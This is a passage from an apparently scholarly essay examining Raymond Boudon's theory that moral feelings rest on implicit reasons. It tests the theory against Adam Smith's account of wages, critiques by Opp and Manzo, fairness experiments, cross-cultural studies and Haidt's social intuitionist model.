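4. A soldier's death is a sacrifice for the country, whereas a miner's death is an accident, so soldiers are entitled to glory and miners are not.
5. Therefore, miners should earn more money than soldiers, to make up for the glory they do not receive.

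An Englishman who heard that soldiers earned more than miners would have felt that something was wrong without needing to spell out this reasoning. Boudon claims that the feeling rested on premises like these. They include both moral principles, such as equal reward for equal contribution, and uncontroversial facts, such as how long it takes to train a miner.

The argument has gaps. Contributions are measured by training and risk, not by what the work achieves. But in the version Opp reports, soldiers preserve the nation's existence, while miners perform only economic activities. If preserving the nation counted as a larger contribution, soldiers would deserve a larger total reward. Their glory might then be just that extra reward, in which case miners and soldiers should receive the same pay. Opp also notes that a person might refuse to count symbolic rewards at all. Even someone who accepts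 every premise can conclude only that miners should earn more, not how much more, because the argument doesn't specify how much money a soldier's glory is worth.

People can be convinced by arguments with gaps in them, so these gaps don't refute Boudon. But they make it harder to believe that everyone reached the same conclusion because this argument was so strong. Boudon calls people who reason this way impartial spectators, meaning people who look for reasons that everybody would accept, although Smith's spectator also has to sympathise.

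The executioner is a simpler case. His job took little skill, and he was idle most of the time. But according to Boudon, the work was so disgusting that people thought he deserved a fairly high salary to make up for it.

Boudon takes his argument about income tax from the work of Stein Ringen. He divides modern societies into the rich, who have enough spare money to turn into political or social power, a middle class with a smaller surplus, and the poor. Social peace and respect for everyone's dignity require help for the poor, and the middle class is so large that it has to provide much of that help. The middle class won't accept this unless the rich carry a heavier share, so the tax should be progressive. But if it is too progressive, the rich will move their money abroad and the whole country will lose. The tax should therefore be moderately progressive, as it roughly is in most Western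 democracies.

Boudon attributes the consensus and its stability to the validity of this argument. That goes beyond the cognitive equilibrium principle, which requires only that reasons seem acceptable. His article also offers no evidence that taxpayers hold these reasons. A middle-class voter might support a progressive tax only because richer people pay most of it, and the argument depends on what the middle class will tolerate. Boudon expects some dissent, but he puts it down to interests, prejudices and passions, or, for some economists, to neglect of the moral side of the issue. If he can dismiss all dissent this way, it is hard to see what disagreement would count against his claim.

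### What Smith wrote about wages

Boudon takes his wage examples from Smith's *On Wages and Profit in the different Employments of Labour and Stock*, Book I, Chapter X of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He presents Smith as asking why people found certain wages fair, but the chapter is mostly about why different jobs pay different amounts.

Smith starts by arguing that competition tends to make all jobs equally attractive overall where people are free to choose and change their work. People would crowd into a job that was plainly better than others in the neighbourhood until its advantages fell to the general level, and they would desert one that was plainly worse. Wages differ because other features of a job make up for low pay or offset high pay, "either really, or at least in the imaginations of men". He lists five such features: how agreeable the work is, how hard and expensive it is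 to learn, how steady it is, how much trust it involves, and how likely a person is to succeed in it. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations. CH 4* also describes this part of the book as an account of how competition and monopoly affect wages and profits.

In a single sentence on the executioner, Smith calls the job the most detestable of all employments and says that it pays better than any common trade in proportion to the work done. He doesn't ask whether anybody finds this fair. His discussion of actors and opera singers makes the mechanism clearer. The public admires their talents but despises people who perform for pay. As a result, few people with the talent are willing to perform for money, and those few earn enormous sums. If the public stopped despising them, Smith says, more people would compete for the work and the pay would soon drop. Public disapproval therefore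 raises the wage by keeping people out of the trade, whether or not anybody thinks performers deserve compensation for it.

Smith says colliers earn a great deal. A collier usually makes more in eight hours than a blacksmith does in twelve, and colliers paid by the piece earn about double the wages of common labour at Newcastle and about three times those wages in many parts of Scotland. Smith mentions danger when he compares the collier's work with the blacksmith's, but he says the collier's high wages "arise altogether" from the hardship, disagreeableness and dirtiness of the work. He doesn't contrast fatal accidents with sacrifices or compare colliers with soldiers.

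Smith later uses soldiers as an example of how young people overrate their chances. Soldiers earn less than common labourers, and active service is much more tiring. Young men enlist anyway, especially at the start of a war, because they imagine a thousand opportunities for honour and distinction "which never occur", and these "romantic hopes make the whole price of their blood." In Boudon's account, soldiers receive glory and the public counts it as part of their reward, whereas Smith's soldiers mostly receive none and work for low pay because they have fooled themselves. Smith says a respectable labourer may consent to his son going to sea, but never to his joining the army, because nobody except the son sees any chance of his gaining anything by it.

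Smith sometimes sounds more like Boudon's version of him. He finds it reasonable that craftsmen should earn somewhat more than common labourers, since they have spent years as apprentices, and he says the pay of lawyers and physicians "ought to be much more liberal". London's coal-heavers, who unloaded coal ships, did work that was nearly as dirty as a collier's and much less regular. If colliers earn two or three times the ordinary wage, Smith argues, it "ought not to seem unreasonable" that coal-heavers sometimes earn four or five times that wage.

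Here Smith does defend a wage by pointing to features of the job, which he expects his readers to accept as reasons. But he is writing for people who may think the pay extravagant, so he can't be explaining a verdict that they all found self-evident. He also supports this defence by arguing that if the coal-heavers earned more than enough to make up for the disagreeable parts of the job, many new competitors would soon drive the rate down.

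So the argument about miners and soldiers is Boudon's own, built partly from Smith's material. The chapter doesn't even show that Smith's contemporaries had the feeling Boudon sets out to explain. The argument can still be treated as a hypothesis about how people might judge wages, and that hypothesis is much more testable than Boudon's historical presentation suggests.

Psychologists could test whether people rely on Boudon's premises by asking them to imagine that a government began to honour miners who died underground with medals and state funerals. If people had been relying on those premises, they should now see a weaker case for paying miners more than soldiers. If they had been thinking of the dirt and hardship, as Smith does, the medals should make little difference. And if they simply regard whatever wages they are used to as fair, their verdict should change only after wages have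 been different for some time.

### Which reasons, and could anyone have predicted them?

Opp objects that the theory has no rule for deciding which reasons cause a belief. He imagines Swiss tennis fans who believe that Roger Federer will win the next Wimbledon. They also believe that he was among the top five players a few months earlier, that he plays better on grass than his rivals, that unemployment is lower in Switzerland than in Britain, and that he is married. Anyone can see that the beliefs about tennis are the likely causes, but only by using common sense, because the cognitive equilibrium principle gives no way to tell which of the four beliefs are relevant.

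Boudon can deal with the example as it stands, because his principle concerns reasons for a belief, and Swiss unemployment is no reason to expect a Swiss player to win. Opp finds this criterion too vague. In the case of the miners, the danger of the work, the dirt, the darkness and the lack of glory could all be reasons for thinking that miners should earn more. We can't tell from their relevance which of them produced the feeling in a particular person, or whether custom produced it instead. Opp adds that an investigator who fails to find a reason can always say that she was unlucky or not clever enough. Asking people directly may not solve this, since they rationalise and try to make a good impression, and Boudon himself says that their reasons are usually metaconscious.

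The problem gets worse because Boudon also allows for "irrational" causes. In one of his examples, Othello accepts Iago's evidence because he is already jealous. Opp points out that Boudon gives no rule for when such causes operate or how they combine with reasons.

In *Reason-based explanations and analytical sociology*, a rejoinder to Boudon's article, Manzo (2012) raises a related objection: by allowing every kind of reason, Boudon gives up the predictive advantage of narrow rational choice theory. Someone who assumes that workers want the best-paid job they can get can predict which job they will take, and will be plainly wrong if they take another. Manzo concedes that once Boudon has postulated a set of reasons, he can deduce consequences from it as well as anyone, and that data can show whether people really hold those reasons. But before anyone has looked at the data, nothing in Boudon's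 theory makes one set of reasons more likely than another. Manzo concludes that it is, strictly speaking, a framework for explanations and not yet a theory.

After reading a draft of Manzo's paper, Boudon wrote to him that a reconstruction of people's reasons is itself a theory. He argued that if it consists of empirical data and acceptable laws, critics who dislike it should find a better one, because nobody can prove a theory true, only show that it is better than another.

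This is a fair defence of one particular explanation. A historian who explains why a king went to war has not failed just because readers can imagine other motives. But Manzo complained about what Boudon could say beforehand, and he answers that the reply shows only that reason-based theories can be falsified. The reply doesn't answer Opp either. We need a standard to pick the better of two reconstructions, and explaining miners' pay by dirt relies on data and laws just as acceptable as explaining it by glory does.

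The reply is also somewhat awkward coming from Boudon. He rejected unconscious forces because theorists inferred them from the effects they were meant to explain. In the miners example, he infers people's reasons from a feeling and then explains the feeling by those reasons, and Smith's chapter contains no separate evidence for either. He could avoid this problem by deriving new predictions from his premises, as he does with the miners' medals, and by asking people whether they recognise the premises as their own. A reconstruction that passed both tests would deserve belief, but the evidence would support only that reconstruction. The general principle would still be what Opp calls an orienting hypothesis, which gives researchers grounds to look for reasons but doesn't specify which ones to expect.

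### Manzo's and Opp's repairs

Manzo proposes to restore some predictive power by looking for "reason triggers", which are factors that make it more probable that particular reasons will occur to people. He suggests three kinds:

- Heuristics, or mental shortcuts. When bad outcomes are rare, for example, people may have good reasons to believe that they are better at avoiding risk than they are.
- The need to belong to a group. People who are anxious about their place in one may express different convictions in different company, or publicly defend opinions that they reject in private.
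- Emotions that arise from comparison. People who compare themselves with the wealthy tend to feel envy and resentment, and may then come to think that the wealthy got their money unfairly.

Each of these triggers would let a researcher make a prediction. Smith's young recruits might be an example of the first, since most of them have never seen how rarely a common soldier wins distinction. Manzo thinks that none of the triggers contradicts Boudon's account of how reasons form, and he notes that Boudon accepted that emotions and beliefs can influence each other. He expects Boudon to object mainly to the amount of psychology involved, because Boudon wanted sociologists to use a simple and conventional picture of the mind.

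The emotional trigger seems to raise a more serious problem. If envy comes first and makes people think that the rich have cheated, then the reasons came after the hostile feeling and support it rather than produce it, as Haidt would expect. Manzo's proposal might therefore make people's stated reasons more predictable while showing that some of their moral feelings don't rest on reasons in Boudon's sense.

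Opp looks for a rule of selection in two theories from social psychology. One is Fritz Heider's balance theory, according to which people find some combinations of likes and beliefs unpleasant and try to change them. Suppose that the draper likes a friend, the friend thinks that miners should earn more than soldiers, and the draper has no opinion. The draper can resolve this imbalance by adopting his friend's view, or by rejecting it and ending the friendship. Balance theory predicts that he will make the easier change, which is usually to agree. The same idea applies to principles. If the draper accepts that equal contributions deserve equal rewards, and thinks, rightly or wrongly, that higher pay for miners follows from this, he will find it uncomfortable to deny that miners should earn more.

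Opp's other theory is value expectancy theory, which psychologists normally use to explain behaviour and which he extends to beliefs. A person considers the consequences of holding a belief B, multiplies the probability p of each by its value U to her, and adds up the results to get the subjective expected utility of the belief:

SEU(B) = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

A person ends up with the belief that has the highest total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the draper values consistency with his fairness principle at 10 and agreement with his friends at 4. He thinks his friends are 50 per cent likely to agree with him whichever view he takes. If he accepts that miners should earn more, he sees a 90 per cent chance of being consistent, so the total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 11. If he rejects the idea, the chance of being consistent falls to 10 per cent and the total is 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 =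 3. Since 11 is higher, he accepts that miners should earn more.

This specifies which considerations matter and how they combine, and it would yield predictions if someone measured the values and probabilities first. A researcher who filled them in afterwards to match what the draper believes would be in the same position as Boudon. Opp also claims that Boudon relied on the wide version of rational choice theory without admitting it. In the miners example, Boudon says that equal pay would create a "disequilibrium" between contributions and rewards. Opp argues that this can matter only if people find it unpleasant and are better off without it, which means they are choosing what is subjectively best for them.

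But keeping a friend is not a reason to think that miners deserve more money. Opp suggests that it is a good reason to adopt the friend's belief, and in everyday speech it might be, but that is a very different kind of reason. The draper would probably begin to doubt his belief if he realised that he held it only to please his friend, but not if he realised that he held it because miners risk their lives. He also couldn't expect strangers to accept his friendship as a reason, so it isn't transsubjective. Opp's repair makes the theory more predictive partly by dropping the requirement that made it a theory about reasons for moral judgments.

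Boudon accepts that people take many of their beliefs from others, and he quotes Tocqueville's remark that we believe a million things on other people's word. But he thinks we follow a friend or neighbour when they seem credible and better informed. Suppose a close friend who knows nothing about mines tells the draper that miners earn too much, and a mining engineer he can't stand tells him they earn too little. Balance theory predicts that he will side with the friend, while Boudon's theory predicts that he will listen to the engineer.

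## Can context change which reasons are valid without making morality arbitrary?

If the draper listens to the mining engineer, his view of miners' wages will depend on what engineers of his time know about mines. A draper in another century would hear different facts and might find a different wage fair. In *Explaining the Feelings of Justice*, Boudon and Betton argue that feelings of justice can depend on context without being irrational, whereas a relativist would conclude that fairness is whatever a society has grown used to. Boudon and Betton think philosophers have gone wrong by looking for simple criteria of fairness.

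Boudon and Betton discuss relativism in *道徳感情（特に公正感）への認知的アプローチ（編集）*, a Japanese edition that merges the article with a version from 2010. Pascal wrote that what is true on one side of the Pyrenees is false on the other. They reply that different customs can express the same value. A man who takes off his hat in a church and covers his head in a synagogue is showing respect in both places. But not all moral variation is like this, and whether the rest is arbitrary depends on how context changes people's verdicts. Context here means the facts, beliefs, roles and institutions that affect whether a consideration counts as a reason.

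### Rainmaking and firemaking

Boudon's favourite illustration comes from Weber. A modern European reads about people who rub sticks together to make fire and dance to make rain. He finds the firemaking sensible and the dancing strange. Boudon says this is because the European is more or less aware that motion can turn into heat, so rubbing sticks looks to him like a real cause of fire. The people who dance don't know this. Both practices rest on theories they accept, so they have no grounds for treating the two differently.

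Boudon calls their ignorance of the laws of energy a parameter of their context. He contrasts parameters with dispositions, such as the "primitive mentality" by which the philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl explained magical beliefs. A researcher can find out whether people know how friction produces heat without considering whether they dance for rain. Nobody can check for a primitive mentality independently, so Boudon rejects it, as he rejects unconscious forces. He also thinks dispositions predict behaviour badly. He cites the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that an authoritarian education can produce either an authoritarian or a liberal personality.

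*Raymond Boudon In memoriam* (Dumez, 2013) reprints an essay in which Boudon sets conditions for explaining a belief by its context. Observation must support every statement in the description of the context. Psychological claims are allowed only if researchers can observe that they are true or if nobody disputes them, as with the claim that people want to survive. The description should also include only what helps to solve the problem. Boudon admits that finding the relevant facts takes scientific imagination, not technique, which partly concedes Opp's complaint that Boudon has no rule for selecting reasons.

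People can see that rain dances often fail, so ignorance of physics does not fully explain the practice. Boudon takes the rest of the explanation from Émile Durkheim. People dance in the season when rain is likely, so rain often follows. When it doesn't, they suppose that someone performed the ritual incorrectly. Similarly, when a result conflicts with a successful theory, scientists may question one of their other assumptions instead of the theory.

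Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the dancers do not believe in the ritual's power and are only expressing a wish for rain. Boudon answers with the anthropologist Robin Horton's work on African converts to Christianity. The converts complained that their new religion, unlike the old one, offered no remedies for everyday troubles. They would be unlikely to complain about this if their old rituals had only expressed wishes.

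Boudon thinks this account avoids relativism because the dancers' belief is reasonable but false. An outsider who knows the laws of energy can examine their reasons, and Boudon says the outsider's view of the two techniques is objectively better grounded. The dancers' context explains why certain reasons convinced them, but it doesn't make their conclusion true.

In the essay that Dumez reprints, Boudon therefore separates how strong a set of reasons is from whether it depends on context. The dancers' reasons are strong but depend on their context. Vilfredo Pareto gave an example of reasons that are weak in any context. Some socialists of his time argued that private property is bad because it is not natural, and what is not natural is bad. This argument is weak because the meaning of "natural" changes halfway through.

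Boudon applies the same distinction to moral beliefs. He thinks the belief that democracies are more likely than authoritarian regimes to respect people's dignity does not depend on context, while the belief that the death penalty is legitimate does. But the death penalty is not much like the rain dance. Dancers who learned some physics and kept careful records would have a strong reason to give up their belief. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die may already know all the facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions. Boudon could still say that this person gives those facts too little weight, but that is not a parameter like ignorance of physics. His reply to relativism works best where moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts.

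### Different facts, different reasons, or no reason

Context can change a verdict by changing what people believe about the facts. Carla stopped blaming Ben when she learned about the crash, without having to revise any moral principle. Boudon and Betton make a similar point about the miners. If robots did the digging, miners would no longer risk their lives, though they might need years of training to operate the machines. The argument for paying them more than soldiers would no longer hold, even if everyone still believed in equal rewards for equal contributions.

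Context can also change whether a fact counts as a reason, and whether it counts for or against an action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this holism about reasons and defends it in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. Dancy says I no longer have that reason if I then discover that you stole the book from a library.

Dancy distinguishes a fact that favours an action from the conditions that enable the fact to favour it. Ben's promise to drive Ana to the hospital favours driving her. The fact that nobody forced him to promise enables the promise to count as a reason, but is not a further reason to drive her. If Ana's brother had threatened Ben into promising, the promise would give Ben no reason to drive her, or at least a much weaker one.

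Dancy uses holism to argue that morality doesn't depend on general principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), that a principle can include the enabling conditions, as in "unforced promises give people reasons to keep them." If they are right, a fact's moral significance can vary from case to case in a regular way. Holism would then be compatible with Boudon's view and wouldn't make moral reasons arbitrary.

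One of Boudon's examples looks like holism. He compares Mills's office clerks, who were indignant when a colleague got a better seat, with passengers on a train. Passengers also argue about window seats, but someone who doesn't get one is usually only annoyed. The passengers are together by chance and have no common task, so a better seat is not an unequal reward for equal work. But Boudon notes that a passenger who has reserved a window seat and finds a stranger in it will be indignant too.

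Having a worse seat than someone else is therefore an injustice in the office but usually just a nuisance on the train. The same principle about contributions and rewards explains both verdicts, given the different facts of each situation. The reserved seat requires another principle, about entitlement, which also applies well beyond trains.

Boudon's comparison with the Israeli kibbutz is harder to treat this way. The founders of the traditional kibbutzim tried to remove every difference between members and even to do without money. Small unjustified advantages then came to look like intolerable privileges. Here the relevant context is a value, equality, so a critic could say that Boudon is explaining the reaction by socialisation after all. Boudon stresses that everyone in the kibbutz had accepted this value. That is a fair answer for the founders, who had committed themselves to equality,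 but it is less convincing for their children, who grew up with it.

Finally, context can change a verdict without giving anyone a reason to change it. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same situation. Boudon wanted to do without this concept. In the essay that Dumez reprints, Boudon discusses the economist Bruno Frey's finding that people in Switzerland and Germany were more willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when nobody offered them compensation. Economists would normally expect the opposite. Boudon answers that the offer changes the situation, because people who are offered money suspect a trick, while those offered nothing feel that the community is asking them for an important service.

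This explanation is plausible, because the offer of money is a real difference between the two cases and may be evidence about the risk. But Boudon also concludes that explaining judgments by context makes the notions of bias and framing unnecessary, which this example doesn't show. One way to distinguish a relevant difference in context from a framing effect is to show people both versions and ask whether they stand by their different answers. A villager might say that the money made her suspicious. She would be much less likely to defend approving of a medical programme when told that it would save 90 patients in 100 but disapproving of it when told that 10 in 100 would die.

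### Choosing how to distribute income

Boudon and Betton reanalyse two empirical studies of fair income distribution. John Harsanyi and John Rawls had each asked what people would choose if they did not know which share would be theirs. Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility, while Rawls thought they would choose his difference principle, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible.

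Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, doubted that philosophers could settle this question by thinking about it alone. A group that has to agree exchanges arguments and makes compromises, and they thought that no single person could understand the lives of the others well enough to predict the result. They therefore asked groups in a laboratory to agree on a principle, offering them these options:

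- maximise the lowest income, as Rawls proposed;
- maximise the average income, as Harsanyi proposed;
- maximise the average, but guarantee that no income falls below a certain floor;
- maximise the average, but limit how far incomes may differ.

After the groups chose, the experimenters randomly assigned each participant to an income class and paid them in proportion to its income. Participants therefore had money at stake without knowing which principle would benefit them most. Boudon and Betton give results for 81 groups of Americans and Poles. Of these, 63 groups (77.8 per cent) chose the average with a guaranteed floor, ten (12.3 per cent) chose the unrestricted average, seven (8.6 per cent) chose the average with limited differences, and one chose Rawls's principle. The American and Polish results were almost the same.

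Boudon and Betton explain this by the participants' lack of information about jobs. Most people accept that incomes may differ if the jobs differ in importance. The participants had good reason to want a high average income and to protect everyone from destitution, but no good reason to reduce differences that might, for all they knew, serve a purpose. According to Boudon and Betton, the agreement between Americans and Poles suggests that these reasons don't depend on culture.

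Self-interest would explain the result about as well. Someone who might end up in any income class will want a high average and some protection against ending up at the bottom, whether or not she cares about fairness. Boudon and Betton come close to conceding this when they describe the choice as a bet. They suggest that participants took more risk than people would if their whole lives depended on the outcome. Agreement between the two countries doesn't help decide between the explanations, since Poles and Americans are both likely to want more money.

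The other study is a better test. In *Judgments of Social Justice*, Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues (1993) asked people to judge economic policies for imaginary societies. According to Boudon and Betton's account, the experimenters told participants how much income differences depended on merit (low, medium or high). They did not pay participants according to their choices, and they discouraged participants from imagining themselves in a particular class. The options were much the same, except that equal incomes replaced the limit on income differences.

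When merit played a small or medium part, most people preferred to maximise the lowest income. When it played a large part, most preferred a high average income with a guaranteed minimum, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had. Hardly anyone chose equality in any of the societies.

Boudon and Betton think people saw the income differences in the less meritocratic societies as arbitrary. Raising the lowest income partly makes up for this, and the experimenters told participants that it would reduce the average less than equality would. Where income reflects merit, the same policy seems to take away what people have earned and may discourage them from working. On this reading, Rawls accurately described what people find fair when incomes look arbitrary, but not what they find fair in general.

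This is good evidence that people's judgments rested on reasons. The experimenters varied one fact that almost anyone would consider relevant to fairness, and the majority's judgment changed in the direction that fact supports. It is less clear that Boudon and Betton have found the right reasons. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants didn't know where the income differences came from, yet they chose as people do when merit explains those differences. Boudon and Betton say it would have been dangerous to reduce differences of unknown origin, but a cautious person might equally think it dangerous to leave them in place.

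Boudon and Betton predict that participants would start to care about the size of the income differences if experimenters presented the incomes as salaries in a company and told them which jobs received which salary. This is an exception to Manzo's complaint about what Boudon could predict in advance.

### Fair prices and fair pay

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys in which residents of Toronto and Vancouver judged the conduct of imaginary businesses. In the best-known question, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for 15 dollars raises the price to 20 dollars on the morning after a snowstorm. Eighty-two per cent of respondents called this unfair, although economists would expect the price to rise with demand.

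Some of their other questions differ by only one fact. In one pair, a company in an area of high unemployment could easily replace its workers with cheaper ones, and it cuts wages by 5 per cent. When the company had been making money, 77 per cent found the cut unfair, but when it had been losing money, only 32 per cent did. This fits the view that verdicts rest on reasons, because a struggling employer can justify the cut by its losses and expect the workers at least to understand.

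Another pair of questions is about a photocopying shop that pays its one employee 9 dollars an hour. Unemployment rises, and similar shops start hiring people at 7 dollars. If the owner cuts the employee's wage to 7 dollars, 83 per cent of respondents find it unfair. If the employee leaves and the owner pays a replacement 7 dollars, only 27 per cent do. A better explanation for the difference than Boudon's principle of equal rewards for equal contributions is that the first employee had come to rely on 9 dollars and the replacement had not, much as Ana relied on Ben's offer. Boudon's principle does not explain the difference because the two workers make the same contribution.

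Kahneman and his coauthors give a more general explanation. They think people regard workers and customers as entitled to the terms they are used to, and firms as entitled to their usual profit. A firm may then pass on its losses but may not use a shortage or high unemployment to increase its profit. They also expect people to accept almost any terms that last long enough. If so, people may be applying sensible reasons to a starting wage that is merely customary.

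One result is hard to explain by any good reason. When a company making a small profit cut wages by 7 per cent during a recession with no inflation, 62 per cent of respondents found it unfair. When a similar company raised wages by 5 per cent while inflation was 12 per cent, only 22 per cent did. Workers lose about the same amount of purchasing power in both cases. Some respondents may have thought that a raise showed goodwill, but most were probably reacting to whether pay was cut or raised. Many would presumably want to revise one of their answers if someone explained that the losses were about equal.

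French survey research by Michel Forsé and Maxime Parodi, and by Forsé and Olivier Galland, suggests which income differences people consider fair in a real society. In Boudon's summary, people accept that pay should depend on ability, responsibility and contribution. They think sports and show-business stars earn abnormally large amounts, but they don't call this unfair, because the money comes from the free choices of fans. They would also accept that a plumber in a struggling firm may earn less than an equally good plumber elsewhere. But they find privilege deeply unfair, for example when a company dismisses the manager who ruined it and gives him a large payment.

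The verdict about the plumbers resembles the Canadian verdict about the company that was losing money. In both cases, people seem to believe in equal pay for equal work but accept a firm's difficulties as an excuse. Boudon also says people don't consider a difference unfair if they don't know where it came from. This would explain why Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants left such differences alone, though it describes their attitude more than justifies it.

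Boudon presents these as the views of "ideal-typical individuals" and gives no percentages, so we can't tell how many people disagreed. The reasons are also partly his own interpretation. Guibet Lafaye (2017), in *Juger de la société française et de ses inégalités*, notes that large surveys don't capture the reasoning behind people's answers. She therefore used a study that combined a survey with a qualitative part to follow the arguments that led people to judge French society unjust. This is closer to the evidence Boudon's theory needs, although people can also invent arguments when an interviewer asks for them.

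### Agreement and disagreement between societies

Boudon believed that moral reasons become clearer over time. He analysed World Values Survey data from Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, the United States and Canada, and found that people across these countries gave similar answers to many moral questions, with systematic differences by age and education. He concluded that each generation had a more rational view of morality, religion and authority than the one before. Like Weber, he called this rationalisation, by which he did not mean inventing reasons afterwards.

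The data are compatible with this conclusion but do not strongly support it. A difference between young and old people may arise because generations differ or because people change as they age. Educated people may have better reasons for their views, or they may have picked up the views of other educated people. The seven countries are all rich and Western, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would accept. Boudon allows that events can interrupt rationalisation, as when religion seemed to be returning after the attacks of September 2001. He may be right, but allowing for such interruptions makes it hard to say what evidence would count against him.

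Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied a much wider range of societies in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*. They told stories about harmful acts to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and the other two in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. In one kind of story, a person takes someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. Participants then judged how bad the act was.

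People in Los Angeles judged deliberate acts much more harshly than accidental ones, while on Yasawa Island in Fiji the difference was small. Other societies fell between them, and the importance of intention also depended on the kind of wrong in the story. Some excuses Ana would accept from Ben might therefore count for much less on Yasawa.

One possible explanation is that people in some Pacific societies think it improper, or even impossible, to say what is in another person's mind. They would then have good reason to discount claims about intentions, since anyone can say he took the bag by mistake. But the stories included what the person was thinking, so doubts about other minds can't be the whole explanation unless participants judged the stories as they would judge events in ordinary life.

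People in different places may also have had different questions in mind. Someone asked how bad an act was might consider how wicked the person who did it was, or how much he now owes the victim. Intention matters much more to wickedness than to compensation. Los Angeles courts, for instance, make careless drivers pay for damage they did not intend. If the Yasawans were thinking mainly about repairing the harm, an American would easily understand their reasons.

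If either explanation is correct, the societies differ in their reasons, as Boudon would hope. But ratings of how bad an act was can't show whether either one is. To find out, researchers would have to ask separately about blame, punishment and compensation, and check whether the societies still disagreed. The result does count against the view that all people automatically give the same excuse the same weight.

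### Framing and order

If changes in wording could easily reverse people's moral verdicts, it would be hard to believe those verdicts rested on reasons. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combines 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which researchers described the same outcomes either positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost.

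In experiments where different people read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the average ratings differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. But journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and when McDonald and her colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.22. If ratings are normally distributed, an effect of that size means that a random person who read the more favourable wording would give a more favourable rating than a random person who read the other one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

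So framing has a real but fairly small influence on moral judgments, though the average may combine large effects in some cases with none in others. Boudon's account could explain some of this influence. A doctor who chooses to mention deaths may be hinting that the number is worryingly high, and a listener who takes the hint is responding to evidence. Probably not all framing effects work this way, and in the rest the verdict changes without a change in reasons.

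The order in which people consider moral dilemmas can affect their judgments too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. In one case, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. People who considered the pushing case first were less inclined to approve of diverting the trolley. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

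Some of these people may have been reasoning well. Someone who has just condemned killing one person to save five may think she should also condemn diverting the trolley, because the cases seem similar, and treating similar cases alike is a respectable reason. But if she had seen the cases in the other order, she might have approved of diverting the trolley without discomfort. She may have had reasons for each step, but the order of the questions gave her no reason to prefer either verdict.

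## If people cannot give their reasons, or give false ones, did they have any?

Someone who condemns diverting a trolley can usually say why, even if she would have approved had she seen the cases in a different order. In other cases, people are sure that an act is wrong but run out of arguments for their verdict. Boudon's theory allows people to be slow to give their reasons, because metaconscious reasons take time to retrieve. The theory is harder to defend if people search and find no reasons, or if the reasons they find played no part in producing the verdict. Psychologists claim to have observed both.

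### Haidt's social intuitionist model

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) presents the main rival to the thesis of implicit reasons. In its social intuitionist model, quick intuitions cause moral judgments, and reasoning follows when needed. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of liking or disliking but no awareness of weighing evidence or drawing an inference. He defines moral reasoning as a conscious activity in which a person works from information about people to a moral judgment.

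Suppose Ana hears about the football match and immediately feels that Ben behaved badly. Carla asks what was so bad about it, and Ana looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made. Her arguments may persuade Carla, but Haidt thinks they would do so mainly by triggering an intuition in Carla. Carla may also come to agree simply because Ana is her friend. Intuition, justification, persuasion by argument and the influence of other people's verdicts are the four core processes in the model.

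Haidt adds two processes he thinks are less common. Ana might reason her way to a conclusion that overrides her intuition, or she might imagine being Ben and have a new intuition that conflicts with her first. Adam Smith's spectators do the second all the time. Haidt makes no claim about how people ought to judge, and he presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

Part of his evidence is that people are bad at explaining their own behaviour. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants received electric shocks, some after swallowing a placebo they were told would cause palpitations and similar symptoms. Those who had taken the pill tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. One of the others suggested that he had got used to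 shocks by building radios as a boy. Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour are often looking for a plausible cause rather than remembering the actual one.

Haidt thinks people justify moral judgments in the same way, using ideas about right and wrong that their culture supplies. Young children, for example, may say an act is wrong because the person who does it will get punished. But the same children think hitting and pulling hair are wrong even when nobody punishes these acts, and even when an adult has ordered them. Haidt concludes that a child who mentions punishment is not reporting what led to the judgment and may only be repeating what adults say.

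He is probably right about that, but the child may still have had a reason other than the false one they gave. If the child still thinks hitting is wrong when it isn't punished, something else about hitting must matter to them, and the obvious candidate is that it hurts.

Haidt's definitions allow an implicit reason to help produce an intuition, since he insists that intuition is a kind of cognition and that only its result is conscious. He denies only that conscious reasoning causes most moral judgments. Boudon could agree, since he never supposed that a Pharisee consciously went through the argument about fair exchange. They disagree about what produces the intuition and how far people's explanations reveal it. Moral dumbfounding seems to favour Haidt, because people keep their verdict after apparently losing every reason for it.

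### The original interviews

In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an interviewer questioned about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The students heard three stories. In one, Heinz considers stealing a drug that may save his dying wife. Another is about cannibalism. In the third, siblings Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards, but decide not to do it again.

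The interviewer also offered the students juice into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and offered them two dollars to sign a paper that sold him their souls but said it was not a binding contract. The researchers expected the students to reason about Heinz but to react strongly to the other stories and the offers without being able to explain why.

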